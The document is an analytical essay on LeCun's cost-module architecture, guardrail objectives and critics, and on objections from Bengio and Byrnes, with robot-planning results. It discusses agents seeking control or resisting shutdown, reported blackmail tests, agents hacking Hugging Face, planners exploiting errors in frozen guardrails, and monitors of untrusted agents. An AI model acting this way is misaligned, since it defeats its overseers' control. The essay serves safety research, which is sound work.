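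An outer process modelled on evolution produces System M, including its hard-wired rules. It simulates whole lifetimes of the agent, scores each one with a fitness function, and adjusts the agent's initial design. People write only the fitness function and the simulated environments. Instead of specifying the intrinsic cost, as in 2022, designers of the 2026 version have to specify how to score a lifetime, and hope that the rules which score well in simulation also produce good behaviour outside it. Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint that needs substantial work, and acknowledge that keeping such an agent aligned with its intended objectives may require explicit auditing and the ability to constrain System M.

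### Same terms, different choice

An example shows how much the weights and the critic can change the choice of plan while the intrinsic terms stay fixed. A robot has to carry a hot pan across a kitchen where someone is working. One intrinsic term measures power consumption and the other measures closeness to the person. Plan A takes the long way round, with a power term of 3 and a closeness term of 0. Plan B passes right behind the person, with a power term of 1 and a closeness term of 2.5. For simplicity, each plan gets a single score, which includes the critic's forecast once.

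| Setting | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 1), no critic | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | A |
| Weights (1, 0.2), no critic | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | B |
| Weights (1, 1), with the critic's forecasts | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | B |
| Weights (1, 1), with the true future costs | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 | A |

In the second row, the configurator has reduced the weight on closeness to 0.2, perhaps because the task is urgent. The plans tie at a weight of 0.8, so any lower weight would also send the robot behind the person.

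The third row restores the original weights and adds the critic, which forecasts future costs of 2 for plan A and 1 for plan B. The forecast for A is correct, but the true future cost of B is 4 because the person steps back and the pan spills. The robot chooses B, whose true total is 7.5, over A, whose total is 5. Any forecast below 1.5 for plan B would have led to the same choice.

The hard-wired terms are identical in all four rows, so an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered them and still not know which way the robot would walk.

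LeCun's warning about guardrails concerns complex modulation, and he considers a simple change of weights appropriate for the intrinsic cost. But the second row uses only a simple change of weights. Locking the weight on closeness at 1 would not be enough, because only relative weights matter. If the configurator doubles the weight on power consumption, plan A costs 6 and plan B costs 4.5. The designers would have to limit how far all the other weights can rise, including those on the critic's subgoals, or impose a hard limit that rules out any plan above a certain closeness. In later talks, LeCun calls built-in safety terms of this kind "guardrail objectives".

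The configurator could also lower plan B's cost without changing the weights, because it primes perception to extract what is relevant to the task. If it primes perception for the pan and the stove, and the latent state no longer includes the person's position, the closeness term may be 0 for plan B. The total is then 1, and a hard limit on closeness would not be triggered either.

The separate cost has an advantage here. If the robot logged its terms, weights and forecasts, investigators could work out afterwards that the chosen plan scored 4.5 against plan A's 5 because the critic forecast 1 when it should have forecast 4. They could then retrain the critic or change a weight, and check whether the planner now prefers plan A. But they could not have spotted the error from the log beforehand, since a forecast of 1 looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

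### Counting future costs more than once

The example added the critic's forecast once per plan. LeCun's formula for Mode-2 instead adds it at every predicted step, as part of C(s). If the critic forecasts all future discomfort, the formula counts some of it several times.

Take two plans of three steps, with weights of 1 and no costs after the third step. Plan X has an intrinsic cost of 4 at step 1, and plan Y has an intrinsic cost of 2 at step 3. Suppose the critic gives the exact sum of all later intrinsic costs at each state.

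| | Intrinsic cost at steps 1, 2, 3 | Critic at steps 1, 2, 3 | Sum of C over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Plan Y | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 6 |

The agent chooses X, which causes twice as much discomfort, even though the predictions and the critic are correct. It does so because the cost at step 3 is counted three times, once when it happens and once in each of the two earlier forecasts.

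Discounting weakens the effect without removing it. If each further step of delay multiplies a forecast cost by γ, a cost at step n of the plan counts (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) times. Later costs therefore still count more than earlier ones, although discounting normally makes them count less. With γ = 0.9, a cost at step 10 counts about 6.5 times as much as the same cost at step 1.

LeCun's simplest critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost at one fixed delay δ, causes less double counting. Costs in the first δ steps count once, and those in the rest of the plan count twice. The paper is inconsistent about what this critic learns. In the main text, training adjusts TC(s_τ) to match the later intrinsic cost, but a figure caption replaces TC(s_τ) with C(s_τ), the whole cost. The caption's version would remove the double counting, since C(s) would equal the intrinsic cost δ steps later. But the critic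 would have to learn to subtract the present intrinsic cost, so a trained module would cancel the hard-wired one, and the planner would ignore intrinsic costs in the first δ steps. The caption is probably a slip, so the main text is the better guide for builders.

Planners with a learned value usually avoid the problem. In TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, add up the predicted rewards for the steps in the plan and consult the learned value only at the end:

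γ^H·Q(z_H, a_H) + Σ γ^t·R(z_t, a_t), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

R is the predicted reward for one step, Q is the value learned by the critic, and H is the number of steps planned. Each future reward counts once. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this as a standard way to make a short plan approximate an endless one. Adding the critic's value only at the end of the plan also limits the effect of the critic's errors. Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far such a planner falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the critic's contribution to that bound shrinks as H increases. If the planner instead adds the critic's value at every step, an error that recurs at each predicted state accumulates as H increases.

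LeCun says that the total is "generally" a sum over time steps, which leaves room for the usual arrangement. When a critic term should be counted depends on its purpose. A forecast of future discomfort should count only at the end of the plan, but a subgoal term can sensibly count at every step. Terver and colleagues, for example, got better plans when they summed the distance to the goal over all predicted steps. The 2022 equations put both kinds of term into TC and treat them alike, so a builder would have to separate them. Otherwise, the number of times a cost is counted acts as an extra weight that would not appear among the weights the configurator reports.

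### Mode-1: acting without the cost

Mode-2 is slow, and it occupies the agent's only world model. For familiar tasks, LeCun therefore proposes Mode-1, in which a policy network A maps the current latent state directly to an action: a[0] = A(s[0]). The policy makes no predictions and does not use the cost. An agent can run several policies for different tasks at the same time, while Mode-2 can handle only one task at a time.

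After the agent plans in Mode-2, training adjusts the policy to bring its output A(s[t]) closer to the action that the planner chose in the same state. LeCun describes this as compiling a skill so that it no longer needs careful planning. The policy can also suggest initial actions for Mode-2 to improve, in which case the cost still determines the final choice.

In pure Mode-1, the cost influences behaviour only through the old plans the policy was trained on. Suppose the kitchen robot chose plan B a hundred times before anyone stepped back into the pan, and trained a policy on those trips. After the spill, the memory holds a future cost of 4, the critic learns from it, and Mode-2 switches to plan A. In Mode-1, however, the robot still walks behind the person. Similarly, if the designers raise the weight on closeness, the change takes effect in Mode-2's next round of planning, but it doesn't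 affect Mode-1 until someone generates new plans and retrains the policy on them.

An agent in Mode-1 fails the third test of an auditable objective, whether changing the cost alone changes the actions. It fails by construction, even if its policy faithfully copies a good planner. Auditors would have to know which mode produced an action. For Mode-1, they would also have to repeat the planning and training, or else test the policy directly, as they would any other network that turns observations into actions.

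The policy also copies the planner's actions without comparing alternatives. In a state unlike those in the policy's training data, a planner would still predict the consequences of actions and score them, even if badly, but the policy outputs an action without doing either. If there was never a child in the kitchen during training, a cost term for closeness to people doesn't protect a child who is there later, because the policy acts without computing it.

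The evidence on how well a policy can follow a planner is mixed, but somewhat encouraging for LeCun's version. In TD-MPC2, the policy learns to maximise the estimated value instead of copying the planner, and Lin and colleagues found that the two diverge. When they added a penalty that keeps the policy close to the actions in the stored data, most of which come from the planner, performance improved by large margins on humanoid tasks. LeCun's procedure trains the policy only to match the planner's action, which would keep the two close in familiar states but gives no assurance about unfamiliar ones.

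LeCun gives no rule for when the agent should use which mode. In Mode-1, the cost module still scores the current state, and the world model may predict one step ahead to learn from its prediction error. A designer could have the cost module score that predicted state before the agent acts, and switch to Mode-2 if the cost is too high. This would catch a hand moving into a flame, but it would catch the walk behind the cook only if the critic had already learned that such walks end badly.

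## From 2023: the claim of safety by construction and the objections to it

In LeCun's 2022 paper, safety was one of several purposes of the intrinsic cost, along with keeping the battery charged and learning to walk. A year later, it had become a main argument for the whole design. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), his slides for a talk at MIT, divides the cost into a task objective, which measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He claims that such an agent is safe by construction because it can act only by minimising these objectives, and so needs no further training to behave well.

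### Guardrails along the whole trajectory

In LeCun's diagrams, the task cost applies to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state. If ŝ_t is the predicted state after t steps, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

C_task(ŝ_T) + Σ_t Σ_i G_i(ŝ_t),

where each G_i is one guardrail and t runs from 1 to T. This fixes the gap in the 2022 sketch of two-level planning, whose lower level computed a cost only at some of its steps.

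LeCun also puts guardrails at every level of a hierarchical plan. His example is a trip from New York University to Paris. The upper-level plan is to go to the airport, and the lower-level plan covers getting down to the street and into a taxi. A rule against stepping in front of traffic can work only at the lower level, because the upper level's predictions don't include traffic.

LeCun proposes the same scheme for chatbots. The system would plan an embedding of the answer instead of producing the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It would do this by minimising a task cost plus guardrail costs for things like factuality and toxicity, and a language model would then turn the embedding into text. He writes that "Costs minimization gives guarantees" and that such a system would not need reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fine-tuning a language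 model on people's ratings of its answers. But the guardrails score the embedding, so any guarantee would cover only the embedding unless something also checked the text.

LeCun has two arguments that fine-tuning is not enough. The weaker one is that the chance of a correct answer falls as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun now makes an exception for some kinds of long output that a single error can ruin. Park Ji-eun (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes him as saying that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software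 development.

The better argument is that a planner computes its guardrails anew for every plan, including plans for situations that nobody anticipated. If a robot has a limit on how hard it may press, the planner can check each predicted step against that limit whether the robot is carrying a pan or lifting a patient. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how developers instead fine-tune language models on common questions, which leaves a long tail of prompts that the training never covered. LeCun also told an audience at Brown University (2026) that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous.

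This is a good case for a separate cost. Users' instructions would enter through the task objective, so they could not override the planner's force limit. Engineers could tighten the limit and see the plans change without retraining the world model. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), an updated set of slides for a Harvard lecture, describes the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun used nearly the same words in a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. In an interview with TIME, he went further and said that a system with hard-wired objectives "cannot produce an output" that breaks its guardrails.

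### A term in a sum or a hard constraint

The diagrams do not support that last claim, because they show a guardrail as one term in a sum. A planner that minimises the sum will violate the guardrail if doing so improves task performance enough.

Suppose plan A has a task cost of 6 and a guardrail cost of 0, while plan B has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 4. The totals are 6 and 5, so the planner chooses B. Doubling the guardrail cost changes the totals to 6 and 9, and the planner chooses A. In general, if the task costs of any two plans differ by at most D, and the smallest violation costs g, a weight above D/g on the guardrail cost rules out every violation as long as some plan has none. Here that threshold is 5/4. Designers of a real system would have to know D, which is difficult when the task cost is a distance between learned embeddings. They would also have to decide the size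 of the smallest violation that counts.

In 2026 LeCun described the guardrails as constraints that the system must obey. A hard constraint discards any plan above a limit, however well it does on the task. This removes the trade-off, but the designers need a rule for what to do when no plan satisfies the constraint. Stopping is usually fine for a robot arm at a table but may be disastrous for a car on a motorway. When the future is uncertain, nearly every plan has some chance of breaking a rule, so someone also has to choose an acceptable chance. LeCun's slides allow planning for either the average case or the worst case. A plan with a 1% chance of a guardrail cost of 100 has an average cost of 1, so it beats a plan with a certain cost of 2 on average but is far worse in the worst case, where its cost is 100.

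In both versions, the guarantee covers predicted costs, so it holds in the world only if the predictor forecasts the harm and the guardrail responds to it. The MIT slides list relevant problems as unsolved: planning with inaccurate world models, preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, and learning cost modules. The last problem matters because guardrails for toxicity or factuality, like the 2022 term for joy, would have to be trained networks, and their errors would remain after they were frozen. Safety by construction was therefore a research goal in 2023, and LeCun had not shown that any existing system had achieved it.

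On one of the last MIT slides, he proposes solving alignment by trial and error and by testing in sandboxes, closed environments where a system can do no harm. He adds that people already know how to design objectives for human and superhuman entities, because they make laws. The comparison is useful, but it is an argument against immutability, because legislatures amend laws when people find loopholes, and courts decide what the wording means in cases that nobody foresaw. An immutable cost term can't be amended or reinterpreted in this way until its designers release a new version.

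### The exchange with Yoshua Bengio

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Yoshua Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, and is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI. LeCun replied in a post, which is reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). According to LeCun, Bengio thinks goals could bias a system in dangerous ways by giving it drives and desires, and wants to model AI on an idealised human scientist.

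LeCun rejects the premise because he doubts that any system can do something useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thinks this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Contrary to Bengio, he recommends building systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

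Bengio's own statements are narrower than "no goals". The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that he worries about goals "that we did not put in". He compares training an AI to raising a tiger cub, which may or may not grow into a friendly adult. He told Fortune (2026) that systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, mislead their users or resist being shut down. The magazine cites tests in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown. These examples concern objectives that arise in training, unlike those in LeCun's post, which designers write down.

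Bengio does not rule out agents either. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he conceded that he could have explained this better, because he had put so much emphasis on predictors that are not agents. His plan begins with a predictor that is trained without reinforcement learning and, like a weather model, has no stake in the outcome. Developers would then build more capable systems on top of it. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* suggests using such predictors as monitors that reject potentially dangerous inputs to, or outputs from, untrusted AI agents.

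The two designs are more alike than the exchange suggests. Both separate a model of how the world works from whatever decides what to do, and both LeCun's world model and Bengio's predictor learn by prediction. If unintended goals come mainly from training a system on outcomes, the critic and the policy network deserve the most suspicion in LeCun's design, because the critic learns from costs and the policy network copies plans chosen for their low cost.

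LeCun bases trust in the system on the planner having no way to act except through the cost, whereas Bengio bases it on the predictor's honesty. In the keynote talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people could ask such a predictor what it judges to be true, whereas a language model might only repeat what a person would say. In his view, the predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. He also argues that predictors with agendas of their own make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

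LeCun's objection partly applies to this plan too. Somebody has to specify the definition of harm and the threshold that the monitor uses to block actions, so the plan also faces the specification problem, though people could at least state the definition in words instead of in terms of learned latent states. Bengio's objection also applies to LeCun's proposal, because "can do nothing else" is true only if every trained part does its own job and nothing more.

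The approaches could also be combined by having a planner use Bengio's predicted probability of harm as one of its guardrails. The planner would then search for plans that the monitor rates as safe, whether or not the rating is correct. Bengio's argument that deceptive predictors are rare does not cover ordinary prediction errors that a planner happens to find. His emphasis on confidence might cover them if the planner also rejected every plan for which the monitor's prediction was uncertain.

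LeCun, who has left Meta and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, continued to dismiss the larger fears in 2026. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents were "totally preventable", including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

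If he is right about the agents, the incident is a case of the specification problem, since they followed their instructions and produced a result nobody wanted. It also bears on his own plan, because developers who look for bad objectives by trial and error depend heavily on the sandbox, and he thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul later that month, according to Park, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, although in 2023 he had written that nobody could make such models non-toxic. Perhaps he thinks fine-tuning is good enough for today's models and only more capable ones will need guarantees.

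### Drives that give reasons to seek control

The most detailed objection to the cost module itself appeared a few months before the MIT talk. Steven Byrnes, a full-time researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of LeCun's architecture. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to make the agent both highly capable and either controllable or motivated by human welfare.

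The argument starts with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to stay in operation, gain resources and prevent others from changing its goal. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Byrnes applies this to three terms from LeCun's paper. An agent that must keep its battery charged, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to charm them into recharging it or, better, to get its own access to electricity. An agent that must avoid pain has a reason to gain control over anyone who might cause it. A curious agent has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from new experiences.

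LeCun had answered Russell years earlier, in an online discussion recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He thought the problem would arise only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective.

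These replies apply better to errands such as fetching coffee, which end, than to the 2022 design, whose battery term remains for as long as the robot runs. An article LeCun quoted in the same discussion reports him as saying nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, but his 2022 paper models one of the intrinsic terms on hunger. The paper's ban on outside changes to the intrinsic cost would also make it harder to add new terms.

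Byrnes considers two possible solutions. Designers could remove the three drives, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. Or people could treat their AIs well, as they do employees, who also get hungry and bored. Byrnes replies that employees usually have other motives, including kindness and respect for norms. An agent without those might cooperate only while it benefited from doing so.

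Nobody can test this part of the argument on existing robot planners. To plan around people who might not recharge it, an agent needs actions that can influence those people, a predictor that represents their decisions, and plans long enough for the influence to take effect. A planner that pushes a block to match a goal image has none of these, and it has no cost term for a low battery. The blackmail tests are some evidence that AI systems can act to avoid a shutdown. But they used a language model without a separate cost module, so they don't show that a battery term would lead an agent to do so.

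### A frozen classifier and a critic under search

LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build the social terms that are meant to make the agent kind, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether they are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The frame's score would be a weighted average of the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the score, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

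Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they deliriously thank it for leaving the drugs on. The frozen network might give this scene the highest scores on the first four questions and detect no pain. Byrnes does not conclude that the agent would do this, just as knowing that heroin is pleasant does not compel a person to buy it. The example shows that a score can be sensible on ordinary video and still rank something terrible very highly. The second test of an auditable objective is to identify what the cost ranks best, which here is a scene that no rater would have seen.

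The classifier has to generalise from the frames that people rated to everything the agent may later encounter. The critic then has to generalise from the intrinsic costs the agent has already experienced to the costs of plans unlike any it has tried. The critic could wrongly forecast a low cost for a strange plan even if the classifier were perfect, and any mistakes the classifier made would carry over into the forecasts of even a perfect critic.

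Planning makes both problems worse because the agent carries out the plan that scores best, and a plan may score best because of an error in its favor. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and its score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the best-scoring of 100 plans will appear about 2.5 units better than it is. With 9,000 plans, the number in one round of planning for Push-T, the gap is about 3.8, and with a million it is about 4.9.

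Real errors are not independent, and a good cost may separate plans by much more than its errors do, in which case the selection does little harm. A planner that uses gradients, as LeCun prefers, could do worse than the calculation suggests, because it could follow the slope of the cost to an error instead of finding one by chance. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that edits films of happy people and finds textures that the frozen classifier scores absurdly highly. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and making networks robust to them was an unsolved problem when Byrnes wrote.

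One defence is to penalise plans that take the agent out of distribution, into situations unlike its training data. Byrnes thinks this could be the start of a promising approach, but worries that the obvious versions would stop an agent from learning or inventing anything new. That limitation matters less for a warehouse robot than for the AI scientist Byrnes has in mind.

In the comments under the post, Byrnes distinguishes the claim that the intrinsic cost, as LeCun loosely describes it, will "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill people from the claim that nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to believe the AI won't want to. The first claim is stronger than the argument can support, because it depends on a guess about how LeCun would build the cost terms and on the untested step about seeking control. The second is much easier to defend and is already a serious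 problem for a design promoted as safe by construction.

Byrnes thinks a solution may exist, because people have something like an intrinsic cost and are often kind. He guesses that the human version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what they are. It might also work only for someone who grows up in a human body among other people. He therefore argues that researchers should solve this part before the rest of the architecture, since otherwise they might learn to build capable agents before they learn to build safe ones. He still treats the problem as open. His later posts include *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) and, from July 2026, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*.

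### Latent states that change under a fixed cost

A commenter objected that Byrnes's classifier takes video frames as input, whereas LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states. Byrnes agreed that using latent states might reduce the first generalisation problem, since they could represent "a person in distress" more directly than pixels do. But it would make labelling harder. If someone feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, Byrnes would want a low cost when the latent state represents the comfort and a high cost when it represents the distress, and people can't tell from a list of numbers which one it represents.

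Byrnes then raised a difficulty that the post had left out. The latent states keep changing as the encoder learns, but the intrinsic cost that takes them as input is supposed to stay fixed. "I'm confused about how this is supposed to work", he wrote. This is a form of what de Blanc called an ontological crisis, and it could arise in any agent that keeps training its encoder.

The usual training of a JEPA does not prevent the latent space from changing in a way that makes a frozen guardrail wrong. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, and the guardrail uses the first as a measure of danger. A scene with a person close by has the latent state (3, 0), so its guardrail cost is 3. If further training rotates the latent space by a quarter turn and the predictor adjusts to match, the same scene becomes (0, 3), and the guardrail gives it a cost of 0.

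A rotation leaves the distance between any two points unchanged, so the squared prediction error stays the same. SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWorldModel, pushes the embeddings towards an equal spread in every direction, and it penalises all rotations of them equally. The training loss therefore doesn't show that the guardrail has stopped working. The straight-line distance to a re-encoded goal image would also be unchanged by the rotation, which is an advantage of goal-image costs over fixed terms. Real training would probably change the latent space gradually, and not only by rotation. How quickly a frozen guardrail would degrade is an empirical question.

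Designers could freeze the encoder, but the agent could then no longer learn to perceive anything new. They could instead refit the guardrail after each change to the encoder, but the guardrail would no longer be immutable, and someone would have to check every new version. For some terms, they could bypass the encoder and use a direct sensor reading, such as a battery gauge, which changes to the latent space don't affect. But planning also needs future readings, so the agent would need a trained module to predict them, and designers would have to update that module as the encoder changed.

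Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, replied that mutability is a matter of degree. A module that never changes while the agent is running still learns, but very slowly, as engineers replace it between versions. Leventov thinks it matters that the other parts do not outpace it. Developers could slow down the world model's learning too, so that the critic, the tools for interpreting latent states and people's understanding of the system could keep up. The upper levels of the world model might have to stay fixed within each version of the AI, and perhaps change little over any five-year period, which Leventov considers the minimum time society would need to adjust to a new kind of mind.

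This is a sensible account of what immutability could mean in practice. It treats immutability as a release process instead of a property of the code, and people can test the cost against the new latent states during that process. But it also gives up much of what LeCun wants, which is an agent that keeps learning how the world works. A company that kept its world model nearly constant for five years would face great pressure from competitors that kept updating theirs.

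Leventov also suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into readable text, but did not know how to train them alongside the critic. He developed his ideas in a May 2023 post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (H-JEPA is LeCun's hierarchical version of the architecture). In a longer article later that month, he proposed that such an agent learn from the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built on a language model. That would give the agent many more examples of good conduct than engineers could write as cost terms. But the objective would then depend on how well the language model behaves, and LeCun wants to move away from systems that imitate human text.

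### Knowing which part is the critic

Byrnes grants that LeCun's architecture has one advantage for safety research. The world model and the critic are separate data structures. Each may consist of a trillion uninterpretable numbers, but researchers know where each structure is, what it does and how training updates it. They could therefore replace the critic and leave the predictor alone, for example, or concentrate their interpretability work on the critic. Byrnes suggests that if people understood a trained critic well enough, they could connect what the designers want directly to what the agent pursues, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

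Another commenter doubted that the modules would keep to the roles their labels suggest. The critic may learn its own partial model of the world, the actor may learn to evaluate outcomes, and value judgments may enter the world model. The critic may also forecast the cost poorly, and the actor may end up maximising something other than the critic's score. The inflated values that Lin and colleagues measured in TD-MPC2 are an example of poor forecasting by a critic. Byrnes replied that the central danger doesn't depend on modules mixing roles, because the agent could carry out a terrible plan even if every module did its own job.

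Another comment was that an agent with a high intrinsic cost for witnessing harm might cause harm and avoid observing it, much as people sometimes order something harmful and make sure that no report of it reaches them. Hibbard's remedy, a utility over the inferred state of the world, would help if the model continues to represent harm that the agent no longer observes. A guardrail on predicted states works the same way, but only within the planning horizon. If the planner predicts ten steps ahead and the harm comes at step fifty, the guardrail never scores it unless a critic forecasts it.

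Researchers could examine the rest of the argument without a superintelligent agent. They could train a small network to rate how safe a scene looks from a JEPA's latent state, freeze it, and add it to an existing robot planner as a guardrail. They could then increase the number of candidate plans and compare the guardrail's scores with people's judgements of what the robot did. If Byrnes is right about search, the gap between the scores and the judgements should grow. To test the critic, they could compare its forecasts with the costs that followed, in familiar and unfamiliar settings. They could also continue to train the encoder and check whether the frozen guardrail still rates a fixed set of dangerous scenes as unsafe.

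Success in such tests would not show that a guardrail will hold for an agent that can invent new technology, because a wider range of actions lets the agent reach more situations in which the cost is wrong. Failure would be more informative, since a guardrail that a tabletop robot can get around by accident is unlikely to hold against the far more capable planners for which LeCun proposes it.

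## 2024 to 2025: robots that plan toward a goal image

While this argument went on, LeCun and colleagues at New York University and Meta were building planners whose only cost is the goal-image energy, with no drives or guardrails. These planners are still useful for judging the idea of a separate cost, because you can find out what such a robot pursues by examining only a formula, a goal image and an encoder.

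### DINO-WM

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained only a predictor and kept its image encoder frozen. The encoder was DINOv2, which Meta had trained on a large collection of pictures. DINOv2 divides an image into 14 × 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so a latent state has 75,264 numbers, compared with 192 in LeWorldModel. The predictor has about 19 million parameters and learns from recorded movements, many of them random, without any rewards. The cost of a plan is the goal-image energy in its squared form, ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖².

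In simulation, with 50 goals per task, DINO-WM succeeded in 98% of attempts in a maze, 96% in a world of two rooms joined by a door, 92% with a two-jointed arm and 90% on Push-T. The world model DreamerV3 did slightly better in the maze and the two rooms, but succeeded in only 64% of attempts with the arm and 30% on Push-T. TD-MPC2 failed every attempt on all four tasks. Zhou and colleagues gave neither DreamerV3 nor TD-MPC2 the rewards they were designed to learn from.

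They then changed the encoder and kept the cost formula the same. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Encoder | Maze | Two rooms | Arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, a vector for each patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, one vector for the whole image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, one vector for the whole image | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues think a single vector loses spatial details that a robot needs to handle objects. Each encoder also had its own predictor, so some failures may come from poor predictions rather than a poor cost. Either way, whether the same formula works can depend on the encoder.

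In the usual version of the arm task, only the tip of the arm has to reach a target. Zhou and colleagues required the whole arm to match the pose in the goal image, which is fair to a planner given only an image. But a test that defines success as matching the image can't measure any difference between the image and what a person wanted, which is part of the specification problem.

DINO-WM also depends heavily on its training data. Its success rate on Push-T rose from 8% when the predictor was trained on 200 recordings to 92% with 18,500. With block shapes absent from its training data, it succeeded in only 34% of attempts. Planning was also slow, taking 53 seconds to search through 1,000 predicted futures.

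Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder, a separate network that turns latent states back into pictures, so that people can view the predictor's output. The planner doesn't use it. When they let the decoder's errors influence the predictor's training, success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%. This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that designers may do better to add a decoder afterwards than to train the predictor to produce states that are easy to decode.

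### V-JEPA 2-AC

Seven months later, Assran and colleagues applied the same idea to real robots. They froze the billion-parameter encoder from V-JEPA 2 and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters. The two together make up V-JEPA 2-AC. The encoder encodes each camera frame as 360,448 numbers, with 1,408 for each of 16 × 16 patches.

Assran and colleagues trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failures, and the training used no labels for the task or its outcome. It did use the state of the gripper in each frame, given as seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later.

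Training minimised the sum of two losses. The teacher-forcing loss measures how well the model predicts each next frame when it has the real frames up to that point:

L_teacher = (1/15) · Σ ‖ẑ_{k+1} − z_{k+1}‖₁, with k running from 1 to 15.

The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The rollout loss makes the predictor work from its own output, as it must whenever it looks more than one action ahead. The model receives the first frame and two actions, predicts the second frame, uses that prediction to predict the third, and is penalised for its distance from the real third frame:

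L_rollout = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁.

P is the predictor, and s₁ is the state of the gripper at the start. The planner's energy has nearly the same form:

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁.

The only real change is that the goal image's embedding replaces the embedding of the frame that actually followed. Neither loss trained this distance to measure how far the robot is from its goal.

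To choose an action, the planner samples 800 candidates, keeps the best ten, and repeats this for ten rounds. In the robot trials it planned only one action ahead, so it chose the movement that would immediately make the scene look most like the goal image. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were relatively unlike the training data. This limit is a hard constraint, the kind LeCun wants for guardrails, but it is meant to keep the predictor accurate. It stays the same whatever is near the gripper, whether a wall or a person's hand.

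### Trials in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, and collected no new training data in either. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps camera images and a goal image directly to actions. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on Droid. The table gives the average success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

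| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

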